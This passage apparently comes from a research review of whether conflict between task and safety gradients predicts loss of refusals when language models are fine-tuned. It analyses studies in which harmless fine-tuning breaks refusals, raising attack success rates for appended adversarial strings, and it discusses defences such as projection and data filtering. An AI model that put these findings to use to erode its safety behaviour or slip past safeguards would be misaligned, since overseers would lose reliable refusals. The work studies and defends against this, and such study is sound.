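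The better evidence for coexistence is behavioural. When the researchers added together the weight changes from four separately trained models, the combined model kept 94 per cent of single-task performance if the four had been trained with reinforcement learning, but only 65 per cent if they had been trained with supervised learning. Removing one task's weight change lowered accuracy on that task by 7.1 points on average and left accuracy on the other tasks about the same.

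All of these tasks reward correct reasoning. Zhu and colleagues did not measure refusals or any other safety objective, so their results don't show whether a safety gradient would also be orthogonal to the reward gradient.

### CORD: conflict inside a web-shopping agent

*CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured conflict between two objectives in agents that act over many steps. One environment was WebShop, a simulated store where the agent searches for a product, picks options such as size and colour, and buys it. The first objective, optimised with GRPO, is a reward for buying the right item. The second is distillation, in which a teacher scores each token the agent produces. The teacher is the same model with extra written advice in its input.

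The two gradients had a negative cosine in 1,322 of 2,741 mini-batches, or 48.2 per cent. Two random directions in weight space also have a negative cosine half the time, so the figure is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that gradients under reinforcement learning are nearly perpendicular. Because the figure counts only signs, it could reflect either strong conflict in half the batches or noise around zero.

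CORD leaves one gradient unchanged and projects the other, either always or only when the two conflict. The table shows the percentage of successful purchases for two weights on the distillation loss.

| Rule | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| Protect reward, on conflict | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| Protect reward, always | 62.7 | 61.3 |
| Protect distillation, on conflict | 58.4 | 61.9 |
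| Protect distillation, always | 38.9 | 62.1 |
| PCGrad | 63.1 | 58.9 |

The 38.9 shows the danger of protecting an objective that has a tiny weight. Projection doesn't depend on the length of the protected gradient. If s is (1, 1), which agrees with r = (4, 0), constant projection turns r into (2, −2) and halves the progress on reward, however small the weight on s. With a tiny weight, the distillation term adds almost nothing in return. This independence from weight would suit a safety objective, which should still constrain the update when its gradient is short.

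But the same rule gave 62.1 at the higher weight, although it removes just as much of the reward gradient there. Each figure comes from a single training run, and its four evaluations all used the same trained agent, so differences between runs could account for much of the variation in the table.

The same caution applies to the gains with three existing training recipes. When the reward gradient was protected in conflicts, success on WebShop rose by 3.6 and 3.9 points for two recipes and fell by 0.3 points for the third. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it rose by 1.5, 3.9 and 15.9 points. In ALFWorld runs with one of these recipes, the weighted distillation gradient was typically about 1 per cent as long as the reward gradient, so projecting it could change an update by only about 1 per cent. Such changes may add up over 150 rounds of training, but a gain of 3.9 points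 is at least as plausibly due to chance.

In the recipe that gained 15.9 points, the gradient of the distillation term makes the agent's own tokens more likely, regardless of the teacher's scores or whether those tokens led to a purchase or a finished chore. Projection may therefore have helped by weakening a faulty objective rather than by reconciling two useful ones.

Both of CORD's objectives serve the agent's current task. A shopping instruction can include a price constraint, but meeting it is part of buying the right item. Yu, Wang and colleagues did not measure a separate safety cost.

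### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included a safety objective in reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with one reward for helpful answers and another for harmless ones. They used both rewards throughout training and set no limit on either.

The two gradients mostly agreed. The researchers recorded no conflicts with a plain sum, and with their full method, ORPG, the projection acted in an average of 6.5 per cent of updates, mostly late in training. ORPG uses PCGrad's two-sided projection when the objectives have equal priority. When one objective has priority, as correct answers do over short ones in the mathematics experiments, ORPG projects only the other objective's gradient.

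ORPG's main contribution is a rule for gradients that agree. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, it dominates their sum. The rule can shift this ratio towards three to one, and shifts it more the more closely their directions align, while keeping the length of the sum the same. Removing the rule lowered the helpfulness score from 5.59 to 5.21 and the harmlessness score from 6.90 to 6.71. Removing the projection lowered them only to 5.56 and 6.86.

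## Experiments on whether gradient conflict predicts lost safety

When r · s is negative, a very small step along r raises the old cost. That much is calculus, but developers want to know about the end of training, which may be hundreds of steps away. People who write that gradient conflict "predicts" lost safety can mean any of three things:

- Next-step harm: if r and s conflict now, the next small step will raise the old cost.
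- Ranking: tasks or examples with more conflict will do more damage by the end of training.
- Necessity: without conflict, the old behaviour survives.

Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others. Smoking is a good guide to who will get lung cancer, for example, but some people who never smoked get it too. Most of the tests use language models, and none uses an agent with a cost limit. (The coffee-mug study did have limits, but its authors recorded no gradients.)

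### From the next step to the whole run

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far ahead next-step predictions hold. They fine-tuned language models on new facts and followed 64 facts that each model had already learned. For each of these facts, they tracked a margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely of three alternatives. This margin works like slack, because the model has forgotten a fact once its margin falls below zero.

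In one experiment, researchers made small changes to the weights during a reference run and recorded how each margin responded. They used these responses to predict the effects of other small changes, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. They then preregistered five forecasts about forgetting over a full run, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest one on which they had tested their predictions.

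A bound on the probability of forgetting worked better than a forecast. Let a be the lowest margin in the reference run, measured from a boundary just above zero. Let R be the most that the margin could shift because the responses themselves change during training. V is an estimate of the variance that random batches add, and c is the largest effect of one step. If R is smaller than a, the probability of forgetting the fact is at most

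exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3))).

With a = 1, V = 0.08 and c = 0.05, the bound is 0.6 per cent if R is 0, 3 per cent if R is 0.2 and 24 per cent if R is 0.5. The proof covers a linear approximation of the margin, so Su and Zhang checked the bound on real runs, and it held in all 112 conditions. A simpler version that ignores R failed in 14 of them. It failed only on facts where R was at least as large as a, though most facts with R that large still survived.

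So measurements from the start of training can give some information about a whole run, provided the gradients change little compared with the slack. These runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the margins stopped changing in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps.

### Low-conflict examples that still broke refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, published in September 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues tested whether gradient conflict is necessary for a model to lose safety. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the released model, one with extra training on 256 safety examples, and one with extra training on about 10,000. For the fine-tuning, they took 100 harmless examples, none of which contained a harmful request or a refusal, from a general instruction dataset. Before this fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 6.2 per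 cent for the released model and zero for the other two.

Each version trained on either 100 random examples or the 100 ranked lowest for conflict by one of two gradient-based methods. The table gives attack success rates after training, in per cent.

| Starting model | Random examples | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
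| With 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the loss of safety in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points. In the sixth, it did worse than random selection (70.6 per cent against 63.4). No selection came close to preserving the refusals. The level of conflict therefore affected how much safety was lost, but safety collapsed even without high conflict.

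Guo and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their results section. In their introduction they go further, calling the collapses "comparable" and ruling out conflict as the primary cause. A fall from 83.0 to 54.2 is too large for the collapses to count as comparable.

Every figure is an average over only two random seeds. Elsewhere in the paper, the same three models have rates of 75.4, 85.7 and 59.6 per cent after training on 100 examples from the same dataset. These rates differ from the random column by 1 to 4 points, so the 29-point drop is probably real, but the 7-point reversal could be chance. The researchers also write that high-conflict examples did comparable damage, but the comparison table has no figures for them and covers only one model family.

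Neither ranking uses the safety gradient s, which is a bigger weakness. One is based on how each example's gradient compares with the gradient from harmful examples, and the other on how unusual each example's gradient is. In the two-weight example, suppose harmful examples push the weights along h = (0, −1), which raises the old cost because h · s = −1. The reward direction r = (4, 0) is at right angles to h, so a comparison with h would show no conflict, even though r · s = −4. A "low-conflict" set can therefore conflict with s, and the lowest-ranked examples in a dataset may still conflict, whichever measure is used.

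Yi and colleagues, who developed SafeGrad, did compare the new task's gradient with s and found a cosine near zero on clean data. This doesn't contradict the collapse, because their clean data consisted of sentences to classify, whereas Guo and colleagues trained on open-ended instructions and updated every weight.

The choice of trainable weights alone makes a large difference to the attack success rate. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, training on 100 examples produced attack success rates of only 2.4, 24.5 and 11.0 per cent on the three models. With 5,000 examples, the rates reached 44.8, 58.8 and 31.2 per cent. Testing necessity properly would require measuring r · s and the attack success rate in the same run, with the same data and trainable weights.

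### The routing explanation

If gradient conflict is not the main cause, there must be another reason why fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples damages safety so much. Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful. On this account, the link between recognition and refusal depends on the last layers, and fine-tuning disrupts that link while leaving the recognition intact.

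Sharpness measurements support this. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of a layer's Fisher information matrix, computed here from the gradients of stored refusals. High sharpness means some small weight change would alter the refusals a lot. Safety training cut sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. The corresponding rise for science questions was 1.2-fold.

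Part of that rise in sharpness may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is small when the model is nearly certain to refuse and grows as refusing becomes less likely, so sharpness measured after the collapse would tend to be higher whatever caused the collapse. This doesn't explain why the rise was confined to the last layers, so the location of the rise is better evidence for the account than its size.

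Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. But that preference is computed directly from the copied activation, so a figure near 100 per cent was almost guaranteed.

The ease of restoring safety is more persuasive evidence that the model kept most of its knowledge of which requests are harmful. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model that knowledge from scratch. Even without further training, starting the model's answer with an apology cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in another.

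This is still compatible with gradient conflict, because an update that moves against s could be what damages the route. Conflict would then explain which updates break the part of the model that the routing account identifies.

The damage sometimes extended beyond refusals. Llama with 256 safety examples lost 14 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after only 25 updates. The equivalent Qwen model lost 3 points while its attack success rate rose from zero to 72.4 per cent. The Qwen result fits the routing account much better than the Llama result does.

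### Ranking the training data

Ranking training examples by their gradients can be useful even if the ranking does not identify a necessary cause of lost safety. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. They removed the top 20 per cent and fine-tuned three small models on the rest, with three seeds each. For comparison, they removed the same amount of data using a language model that judged each example's content. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

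| Model | All data | Content judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The gradient filter prevented 15 to 22 per cent of the successful attacks, and the content judge prevented almost none. Gradients therefore carry information about risk that is not visible in the text. Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients on a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the ranking does not depend on the exact weights of the model being trained. With the filter, 30 to 41 per cent of attacks still worked, either because the remaining examples also did damage or because the models were never very resistant.

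Another test used models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. It compared gradients from the code examples with those from the harmful answers. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5 per cent of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4 per cent of the time in a Qwen model, where 50 per cent would be chance. The gradients were taken after the harmful behaviour had appeared, so the result helps to trace its source but does not show that anyone could have predicted it.

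Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested whether rankings of harmless examples by estimated risk hold from the riskiest examples to the safest. They took five groups of 1,000 examples from across the ranking and trained a separate model on each. If a ranking is good, the attack success rate should fall from each group to the next. It did so in 10 of 12 settings with their own score, which compares an example's update with directions in weight space linked to safe and harmful behaviour. With an earlier gradient-based ranking, it did so in one of six settings, and in one setting the rate was 3.5 per cent for the group ranked riskiest and 15.6 per cent for the group ranked safest.

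Both rankings in the routing study come from methods that did poorly here. One is based on that earlier ranking, and the other on a method that did not produce a steady fall in any of the six settings. Guo and colleagues may therefore have selected for low conflict less effectively than they intended, and a better ranking might have preserved more refusals.

Training on the 1,000 examples that one version of the new score ranked safest left the attack success rate below 5 per cent in all six settings, while training on the riskiest 1,000 gave rates between 30 and 80 per cent. The low rates may be weak evidence for necessity, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA, under which safety lasts longer anyway. When they updated all the weights of one model, at a tenth of the learning rate used in the routing study, even the riskiest group gave a rate of only 10.7 per cent. Nobody has tested the new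 score under the routing study's harsher training.

### Which old answers disappear

Research on forgetting ranks old examples instead of new ones. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave five language models multiple-choice questions and then trained each model on the ones it got wrong. For every question the model had answered correctly, they calculated the inner product of that question's gradient and the gradient of the new training. Among questions with a negative product, they compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero.

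The smallest Qwen model forgot 48.9 per cent of the strongly conflicting MMLU questions and 1.4 per cent of the weakly conflicting ones. Most of the other combinations of model and test had a similarly wide gap. The clearest exception was a Llama model that forgot 12.6 per cent of the strongly conflicting medical questions and 11.1 per cent of the weakly conflicting ones.

The size of the product predicted forgetting here, but its sign was almost useless. The published percentages imply that the product was negative, indicating conflict, for about 840 of the roughly 880 MMLU questions the smallest Qwen model had answered correctly. Flagging every conflict would therefore have flagged nearly all of these questions, although the model forgot only 188 of them.

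A strongly negative inner product can also come from a large gradient rather than from strongly opposed directions. Questions that the model only just gets right tend to have large gradients. Any disturbance to the model, even one with no particular relation to these questions, might make it fail them first. The comparison does not separate the effect of this fragility from that of gradient conflict.

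An intervention by Yang, Zhan and colleagues gives better evidence that conflict is a cause. They froze each weight whose change would, to first order, hurt performance on the old questions. The smallest Qwen model then learned as many new MMLU answers as under ordinary training but forgot none of its old ones, compared with 21.4 per cent under ordinary training. The method required access to all the old questions used to measure forgetting. In the two-weight example, it would freeze the first weight, and training would stop because r = (4, 0) changes only that weight.

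*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) found almost no relation between gradients and forgetting. Jin and Ren trained OLMo models on 85 new tasks, one at a time, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on documents from the original training data. For the one-billion-parameter model, the inner product of the new task's gradient and the original document's gradient had a correlation of 0.06 with forgetting. Replacing the new task's gradient with the actual change in weights gave a correlation of −0.003.

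Past forgetting was a much better predictor. The product of one number for each task and one number for each document explained more than half of the variation in forgetting, and three such components explained over 69 per cent. Some documents are easier to forget, and some tasks cause more forgetting overall. A ranking based on the angle between a task's gradient and a document's gradient can explain only the remaining variation.

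The two studies disagree less than their results (48.9 against 1.4 and 0.06) suggest. Comparing extreme groups makes a relationship look stronger than a correlation over all cases does. Yang, Zhan and colleagues also trained on some questions from a test and counted how many answers to its other questions flipped from right to wrong, while Jin and Ren measured continuous changes in loss on documents that mostly had little to do with the new task.

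### Conflict without harm in other kinds of training

Doubts about gradient conflict as a predictor began in work on image recognition. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined a main task with additional ones and tested whether the cosine between their gradients predicted the effect on the main task. Each test took one joint step from the same half-trained network and measured accuracy on held-out images. The correlation was weak, and harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

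Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conflicting task can reduce overfitting by slowing the fit to the training images. They found the same pattern when they replaced the additional tasks with a penalty on large weights. This penalty often conflicts with the main task's gradient but can improve accuracy on new images.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, followed whole training runs. They paired image-recognition tasks from CIFAR-100 with random sets of other tasks. More conflict was associated with a sharper loss surface and less consistent gradients, both of which researchers have linked to poor performance on new data. Yet conflict had almost no correlation with test accuracy. On a fish-recognition task, the set of other tasks whose gradients agreed least with the main task's gradients gave the best result.

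These findings apply only partly to retained cost objectives. The network was trained on the main task throughout, so that task's gradient could correct damage from the other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning provides no such correction for refusals. Reduced overfitting is also unlikely to help with a limit that the agent has already learned to stay within.

Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, trained simulated electrical networks with adjustable resistors on two tasks in sequence. Each network learned to turn two input patterns into given output voltages, then learned new outputs for the same inputs. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients at the start of the second task had a correlation of −0.69 with later forgetting, so networks with more gradient conflict tended to forget more. A simpler measure taken from the task description,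 the difference between the two new target outputs, predicted forgetting better, with a correlation of −0.94. This difference is negative when the new task reverses the order of the outputs.

### How the results could fit together

Averaging the safety loss over many examples can hide a rise in the attack success rate. When fine-tuning makes a model more certain to refuse requests it already refuses, the average loss falls but the attack success rate does not. If the same update weakens borderline refusals, the attack success rate rises. The two effects on the loss can cancel, leaving the cosine between the task and safety gradients near zero while the model becomes less safe.

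Features that helpful answers and refusals have in common can hide conflict in a similar way. Suppose a third weight controls sentence structure, and both objectives benefit from raising it. With r = (4, 0, 2) and s = (−1, 1, 2), the inner product is −4 + 0 + 4 = 0. The stored refusals become no less probable overall because better sentence structure makes up for a weaker decision to refuse. Zhu and colleagues show that supervised training on different tasks gives gradients with a positive cosine, assuming that answers share a dominant gradient direction. Reinforcement learning with GRPO cancels that shared direction, so cosines from supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to agents.

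The cosine between two gradients ignores their lengths, so a slight conflict between long gradients can do more harm than a sharp conflict between short ones. This may be why inner products, which include length, ranked forgotten answers well in one study while cosines predicted little in others. But including length doesn't always help. Short answers tend to produce long gradients, and the score of Wang and colleagues worked much less well when those gradients dominated it.

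*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found harm with almost no average gradient conflict. Training a network to predict electrical resistivity as well as hardness made its hardness predictions worse, although the two tasks' gradients had a mean cosine of −0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.028. The paper treats the negative mean as consistent with slight conflict, but it is tiny compared with the standard deviation. The amount of resistivity data mattered more. When it was raised from 5,000 to 25,000 samples, the network went from explaining 87 per cent of the variation in hardness to explaining 76 per cent.

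A safety loss that changes smoothly can rise only if the weights move against s at some point during training. In that sense conflict is always necessary, but it need not be present at the start. A model that refuses almost perfectly has a safety gradient close to zero, so the measured direction of s is mostly noise at the start of training, which is when researchers tend to measure it. Ibrahim saw cosines vary more for tasks where one of the gradients could become small.

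Harm can also lag behind the weight changes that cause it. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the weights moved quickly in a harmful direction while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. Comparing conflict with harm within short stretches of training would have missed the connection.

**Data overlap.** Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that gradients show how two tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. They trained networks to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity and side effects. They define overlap as the number of molecules labeled for both tasks divided by the number labeled for either. On a side-effects dataset where every molecule was labeled for every task, the cosine similarity between two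 tasks' gradients closely followed the correlation between their labels (r = 0.94).

They then split the molecules so that the tasks shared fewer of them. The relationship was too weak to distinguish from noise below an overlap of 30 per cent and consistently strong above 40 per cent. Gradient similarity also predicted whether training two tasks together would help (r = 0.71). Some other results fit this pattern. Ibrahim used tasks with identical inputs and found a clear link between conflict and forgetting, whereas Jin and Ren compared instruction tasks with unrelated documents and found almost none.

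The theory behind the threshold is weaker than the measurements. Gradients from two random halves of one dataset would usually agree when learning the same labels, and would conflict if the labels in one half were reversed. This contradicts Zhang and Cheng's statement that gradients from separate data carry no information about how tasks are related. Their formula for the effect of overlap also rises gradually, without the sharp change they observed. They acknowledge that the 30 per cent threshold is empirical and that their model may fail when tasks use systematically different molecules.

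Harmless instructions and harmful requests have little or no overlap, and neither do episodes at the button and episodes at the faucet. If r comes from the button and s from the faucet, r · s still gives the first-order change in the faucet's cost at the next step, because the two tasks share weights. But the lack of overlap makes it harder to infer a lasting relationship between the tasks from the measured angle between r and s. The angle may reflect which situations the arm happened to visit, and it can change when the arm visits others.

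## Curvature: how safety can be lost without initial conflict

Both r and s depend on the weights, so the angle between them can change during training even if the data stay the same, and a new task that starts with no conflict can develop one later. In February 2026, researchers proposed the alignment instability condition to describe how harmless fine-tuning could erode a language model's refusals in this way. They argue that once the condition holds, the model is bound to lose safety, and that checking only the first update gives false reassurance.

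Fine-tuning on harmless data can break a model's refusals in practice, although a random update would do almost no harm. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and only ten directions in weight space strongly affect its refusals. On average, just one hundred-millionth of a random update's squared length lies along those ten directions. Fine-tuning updates aren't random, so this estimate doesn't apply to them.

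### The three parts of the condition

Let θ* be the weights of the safety-trained model. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss, so that r = −g, and let H be the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which says how g changes as the weights move. F is the Fisher information matrix for safe answers. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small weight change alters those answers most. P projects a vector onto the d most sensitive of them. The condition has three parts:

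- Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε at θ*, so the first update barely touches the sensitive directions.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ at θ*, where γ is positive, so training soon turns towards the sensitive directions.

The curvature of the new task's loss, H, bends the training path, and the curvature of the safety loss, F, determines how much a given movement harms safety.

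### From a bent path to the fourth power

The argument treats training as continuous, with time t equal to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The weights move with velocity −g. As they move, g changes at the rate −Hg, so the path has an acceleration of Hg. To second order,

θ(t) = θ* − t g + (t²/2) H g.

Because of initial orthogonality, the middle term has almost no effect on safety, but curvature coupling makes the last term matter. The movement along the sensitive directions, weighted by F^½, is at least about γt²/2.

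The next step is to convert this movement into lost safety. The proponents assume that the starting model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers. The safety loss is then the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one. It is zero at θ* and can't fall any lower, so its gradient there is zero. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ. Substituting the movement gives

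safety loss ≈ ½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this by 16, which the proponents offer as an explanation for refusals that seem to collapse suddenly. If g had a sizeable component along the sensitive directions from the start, the movement would grow in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t². (The published law also contains a factor of λ, which counts the sharpness twice because γ already includes F.)

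### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has weights x and y, both starting at 0, with a new loss of −x − 0.5xy and a safety loss of 5y². The negative gradient of the new loss is r = (1 + 0.5y, 0.5x). At the start, r is (1, 0), so it has no component along y. As x grows, the second entry of r also grows, which increases y. Here Hg = (0, 0.5), so y is about 0.25t² and the safety loss is about 0.31t⁴. The table gives exact values for continuous training.

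| Time | y | Safety loss | Cosine of r and s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.001 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.020 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 5.9 | −0.61 |

Conflict is absent only at the start. From then on r opposes s, and more sharply as training continues.

### The safety gradient vanishes at a safety optimum

The first cosine in the table is undefined because s = (0, −10y) has zero length at the start. The same happens wherever the safety loss is at its minimum. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses this fact to analyse ordinary forgetting, where the damage close to an old task's optimum depends on the curvature of the old loss and how far the weights move.

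At such a point, r · s does not measure danger. It is zero for the harmless-looking r = (1, 0), but it would also be zero for r = (0, 1), which points straight along the sensitive direction.

Slightly away from the optimum, s is nonzero, but noise can hide it. If a batch estimates the second entry of s with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate has the wrong sign 31 per cent of the time at y = 0.005 and 2 per cent of the time at y = 0.02. The sign of the estimate therefore becomes a reliable warning only after some safety has been lost.

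One way around this is to measure how the weights affect the outputs rather than the loss. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, noted that loss gradients carry little information about examples the network already fits well. They therefore stored the gradients of the network's outputs and removed the part of each update that lay along them. In the example, suppose the safety loss is half the square of an output equal to √10 · y. The gradient of that output at the start is (0, √10), which identifies y as the direction to protect even though the loss gradient is zero. The Fisher matrix identifies y for the same reason.

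### Projection that follows the path

The same network can be trained in steps of 0.1, with r and s remeasured and the one-sided projection applied at each step. In the first two steps s is still zero, so the projection leaves r unchanged and y reaches 0.005. From the third step s is (0, −0.05), and the projection removes all further movement along y. After ten steps y is still 0.005 and the safety loss is about 0.0001, compared with 0.23 and 0.26 without projection. Projection reduces progress on the new task by about 12 per cent.

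The fourth-power argument therefore applies to training that isn't corrected after it starts. Its proponents accept that a continually updated projection could track the sensitive directions, but they conclude that first-order defences in general fail. Their proof doesn't support that conclusion, because some first-order defences, such as SafeGrad, recompute both gradients at every step.

Methods that protect fixed directions, such as gradient projection memory, are vulnerable when the sensitive direction turns. In the example it never turns, so a permanent ban on movement along y would work perfectly. If the safety loss is instead 5(y + 0.25x²)², its gradient and second derivatives at the start are the same, but the sensitive direction turns as x grows, by about 27 degrees when x reaches 1. After ten steps, the safety loss is 1.2 with no protection, 0.31 with the ban on y and 0.002 with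 remeasured projection.

How much curvature matters depends on how fast the safety directions turn in real models. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four language models, each fine-tuned on four ordinary tasks, by comparing the main components of the safety gradient before and after further training. After 16 steps, the cosine between the two was above 0.8 in all 16 combinations of model and task, and it declined gradually with more steps. The models initially answered between 24 and 39.5 per cent of harmful requests, so they were not at a safety optimum and had a gradient to measure.

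The ASCENT method weakens the parts of each task update that oppose the measured safety gradient. The final attack success rate averaged 5.5 per cent when ASCENT remeasured the gradient every 4 steps, 7.5 per cent at every 16 steps, and 11.7 per cent at every 24. However, ASCENT also takes a step that improves safety each time it remeasures, and measuring every 24 steps instead of every 4 means a sixth as many of those steps. Outdated gradient measurements may therefore explain only part of the rise.

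Two other experiments bear on the ageing of stored directions:

- Farajtabar and colleagues trained a network on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Afterwards, accuracy on the first version was 79.5 per cent with their stored directions and 85.5 per cent with A-GEM, which recomputes its gradient. On the four later versions the two methods were within 2 points of each other. Ageing would produce this pattern, since the first task's directions were the oldest.
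- Sun and colleagues also varied how often OGPSA refreshed its directions. Factual accuracy, which fixed directions had failed to protect, was 3.5 per cent with a refresh every 2 steps and 2.9 per cent with one every 10. But on MMLU, fixed directions did best, with 74.9 per cent against 72.4 to 72.9.

Remeasuring therefore usually helps, though not on every measure.

### Is the loss of safety inevitable?

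The claim of inevitability rests on a lower bound for the weighted movement along the sensitive directions:

‖F^½ P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ γt²/2 − √λ₁ ε t − Kt³.

Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F, and K is a constant that depends on how smoothly the gradient changes. At very short times the ε term is larger than the γ term, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. It can become positive only after a delay of at least 2√λ₁ ε/γ. In the first example γ is 1.58 and λ₁ is 10, so with ε = 0.05 the delay is at least 0.2. At long times the Kt³ term dominates and the bound becomes negative again. If √λ₁ ε is larger than γ²/(16K), the bound is never positive.

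The proof has a more serious gap in the step from movement to lost safety. It uses the approximation ½ ΔᵀFΔ, which leaves out terms of order ‖Δ‖³. The weights as a whole move a distance proportional to t, so these terms can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t.

A small change to the example shows that they can matter. Let the safety loss be 5(y − 0.25x²)². At the start, F, g and γ are the same as in the first example, so all three parts of the condition hold. But training moves the weights almost exactly along the curve y = 0.25x², where this safety loss is zero. At time 1 the loss is about 0.001 instead of 0.33, and it grows with the eighth power of time. An appendix restricts the fourth-power law to cases where γ exceeds a constant for the turning of the sensitive directions, which rules this example out, but the main text describes turning as a minor correction.

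The assumption about the starting model is also strong. Even the weaker version in the appendix requires the safety gradient to be zero. A model that answers a quarter of harmful requests has room to improve, so a bend in its training path could make it safer.

Evidence on the role of the safety loss's curvature is mixed. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) suggests that curvature could explain why models forget more when they learn safety before other abilities than in the reverse order. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, however, extra safety training made the safety loss far flatter but did not prevent the collapse. The remaining curvature was still concentrated in a few directions, though.

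Those directions may not be specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) studied five models from the Llama and Qwen families and found that the directions that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour. This is compatible with low-rank sensitivity, which only requires refusals to depend on few directions, but it casts doubt on initial orthogonality. If a new task draws on the same directions as refusals, its first update will probably have a component along them, and the faster t² growth will apply.

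The proponents didn't measure γ in any model, because doing so required too much compute. They also didn't plot safety against training time, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

### The overlap score

They did test whether movement along the sensitive directions correlates with harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. A judge model then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives average ratings.

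| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions chosen by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
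| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The proponents write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. In fact, Llama's rating did not rise after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics.

They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues fell off steeply, as low-rank sensitivity requires. Part of that is automatic, because a Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. For each trained model they then computed an overlap score,

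ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ is the finished weight change, compressed by a random projection to keep the calculation manageable. The score is twice the approximate safety loss from the theory.

When all the weights were trained, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice had overlaps similar to those of openly harmful data. But the score did not clearly separate the instructions chosen by gradient matching from the benign sets, even though both models became much more harmful after training on those instructions. A warning would be most useful here, because a person reading the data could recognise bad medical advice but not these instructions. The mathematics problems also scored as benign, yet on Qwen they did nearly as much damage as the bad advice.

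Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Its proponents suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original F a poor guide, and that the score misses curvature coupling. The second explanation is doubtful because Δ is the complete weight change and already includes any bend in the path.

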